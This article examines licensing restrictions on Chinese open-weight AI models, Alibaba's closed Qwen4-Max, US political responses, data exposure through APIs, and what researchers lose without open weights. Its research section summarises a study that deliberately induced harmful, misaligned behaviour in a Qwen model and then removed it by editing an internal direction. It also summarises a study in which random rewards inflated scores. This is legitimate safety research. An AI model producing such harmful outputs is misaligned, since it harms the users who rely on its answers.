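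A company that crosses a threshold only has to negotiate. Moonshot has reportedly asked large hosts for 30%, but this is an opening position, and the licence does not impose it automatically. Such fees have brought in little so far. The clauses still let developers keep publishing weights without letting the largest clouds sell their work for free, an option Alibaba had for Qwen4-Max but did not use.

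Some licence limits depend on location rather than revenue. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, where Hollywood studios are suing the company over copyright. It also excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, where MiniMax considers the rules too unsettled. People in all these places can download the model, but the licence doesn't allow them to use it. Organisations there can ask for individual permission.

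The licence restrictions seem to depend more on the type of customer than on the size of the model. A car manufacturer, a university or a hobbyist can use nearly all of these models freely, while a company that wants to sell access to them often needs permission. Qwen4-Max is different because Alibaba has withheld its weights from everyone.

### American companies and the response in Washington

Open weights have made Chinese models much easier to adopt in the United States. According to 钛媒体, more than ten outside companies offer Kimi K3, including the American hosts Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean. An American firm can use the model without an account in China and switch hosts if one raises its price.

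On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

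A report by two chairs could affect what Chinese companies publish, even though it does not bind anyone. One reason to open a model is to reach foreign customers who would never send their data to China. If Washington also discouraged those customers from using the weights, the developer would gain less by publishing them. A ban limited to government contractors and infrastructure would leave most of the market open, so this is a reason to expect Chinese companies to publish somewhat fewer open models only if the restrictions spread.

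Alibaba's decision also changes what such a policy would have to cover. The report is about models that Americans run themselves or through American hosts, and nobody can use Qwen4-Max that way. An American company that wants it has to become Alibaba's customer, which a government can detect and forbid more easily than a download.

The United States also objects to how Chinese companies train their models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

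Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That defense answers the complaint about the method but not the one about breaking the terms of service. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. No public evidence settles this disagreement, because the developers do not publish their training data, and opening the weights of Qwen4-Max would not have settled it either.

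### What a foreign customer sends to Alibaba

When a customer uses Qwen4-Max as an agent, Alibaba receives the data the agent works with as well as the customer's questions. Suppose a German engineering firm uses it to fix a fault in its software. The contents of the files the agent reads and the error messages from the tests it runs go to Alibaba. By the end, Alibaba's servers may have received much of the program, along with any passwords left in it.

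| | Open model on the customer's own servers | Open model from an American host | Qwen4-Max from Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the requests | only the customer | the host | Alibaba |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | only the customer | the host, but the customer can use another | Alibaba |
| If sanctions cut off Alibaba's services | the copy still works | the host's copy still works | the customer loses access |

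A contract can limit what Alibaba does with the data, and a data centre outside China may keep the data from entering the country. But Alibaba is still a Chinese company, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The authorities may never want an engineering firm's code, but the firm cannot check, and many companies' security rules forbid the arrangement for that reason alone.

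Promises about data are also hard to verify from outside. In August, Z.ai offered a model anonymously under the name Ox Alpha before revealing that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. 钛媒体 found that OpenRouter listed the provider as keeping users' requests but not training on them, while the coding tool OpenCode said that nothing was kept. Users did not know which company was behind either assurance. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max under its own name, but its customers also have to trust its promises about their data.

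The House report covers open models, but API customers have the same reasons to worry about faults or hidden behaviour, and they also send their data to the provider.

### What researchers lose

Researchers can still ask Qwen4-Max questions and study its answers, but they can't look at the computations behind those answers, change the model to see what happens, or be sure that it will be the same next month.

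Open weights let researchers examine and alter a model's internal workings, as one study did with an earlier Qwen model. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To find out why, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct further training on bad advice until it behaved this way. They then recorded the numbers inside the network while it answered. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless answers gave them a pattern across those numbers, called a direction. Removing that pattern as the model ran eliminated most of the harmful behaviour. Removing it also reduced harmful behaviour in versions of the model that they had trained on other bad material.

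Every step after the first required access to the model's internals. With only an API, the team could have shown that the model gave harmful answers, but could not have found or removed the pattern.

The work also needed a model with only 14 billion parameters. Most research of this kind uses small models, because they are cheap to train and run on one or two graphics processors, and Alibaba still publishes them. Without the weights of Qwen4-Max, however, researchers can't check whether a finding in Qwen4-35B-A3B holds in a model of the same generation with about 70 times as many parameters in its main network. They can test very large models from other developers, such as K3.1 Pro, but any difference might then come from the design or training data instead of the size.

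Being able to compare model families is also valuable, partly because so many researchers use Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded it at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. The training seems to have brought out skills that Qwen already had, so researchers who tested a new method only on Qwen could easily have given the method too much credit.

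Other developers also lose the chance to build on the model without Alibaba's permission. In September the Saudi company HUMAIN released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. MiniMax trained its M3 model on more than a trillion additional tokens of Arabic text, and the resulting model came first on five of seven Arabic benchmarks, according to 钛媒体. HUMAIN could afford to hire the original developer. A university or smaller company could attempt a more modest version for its own language if it had open weights, but only Alibaba can train Qwen4-Max further.
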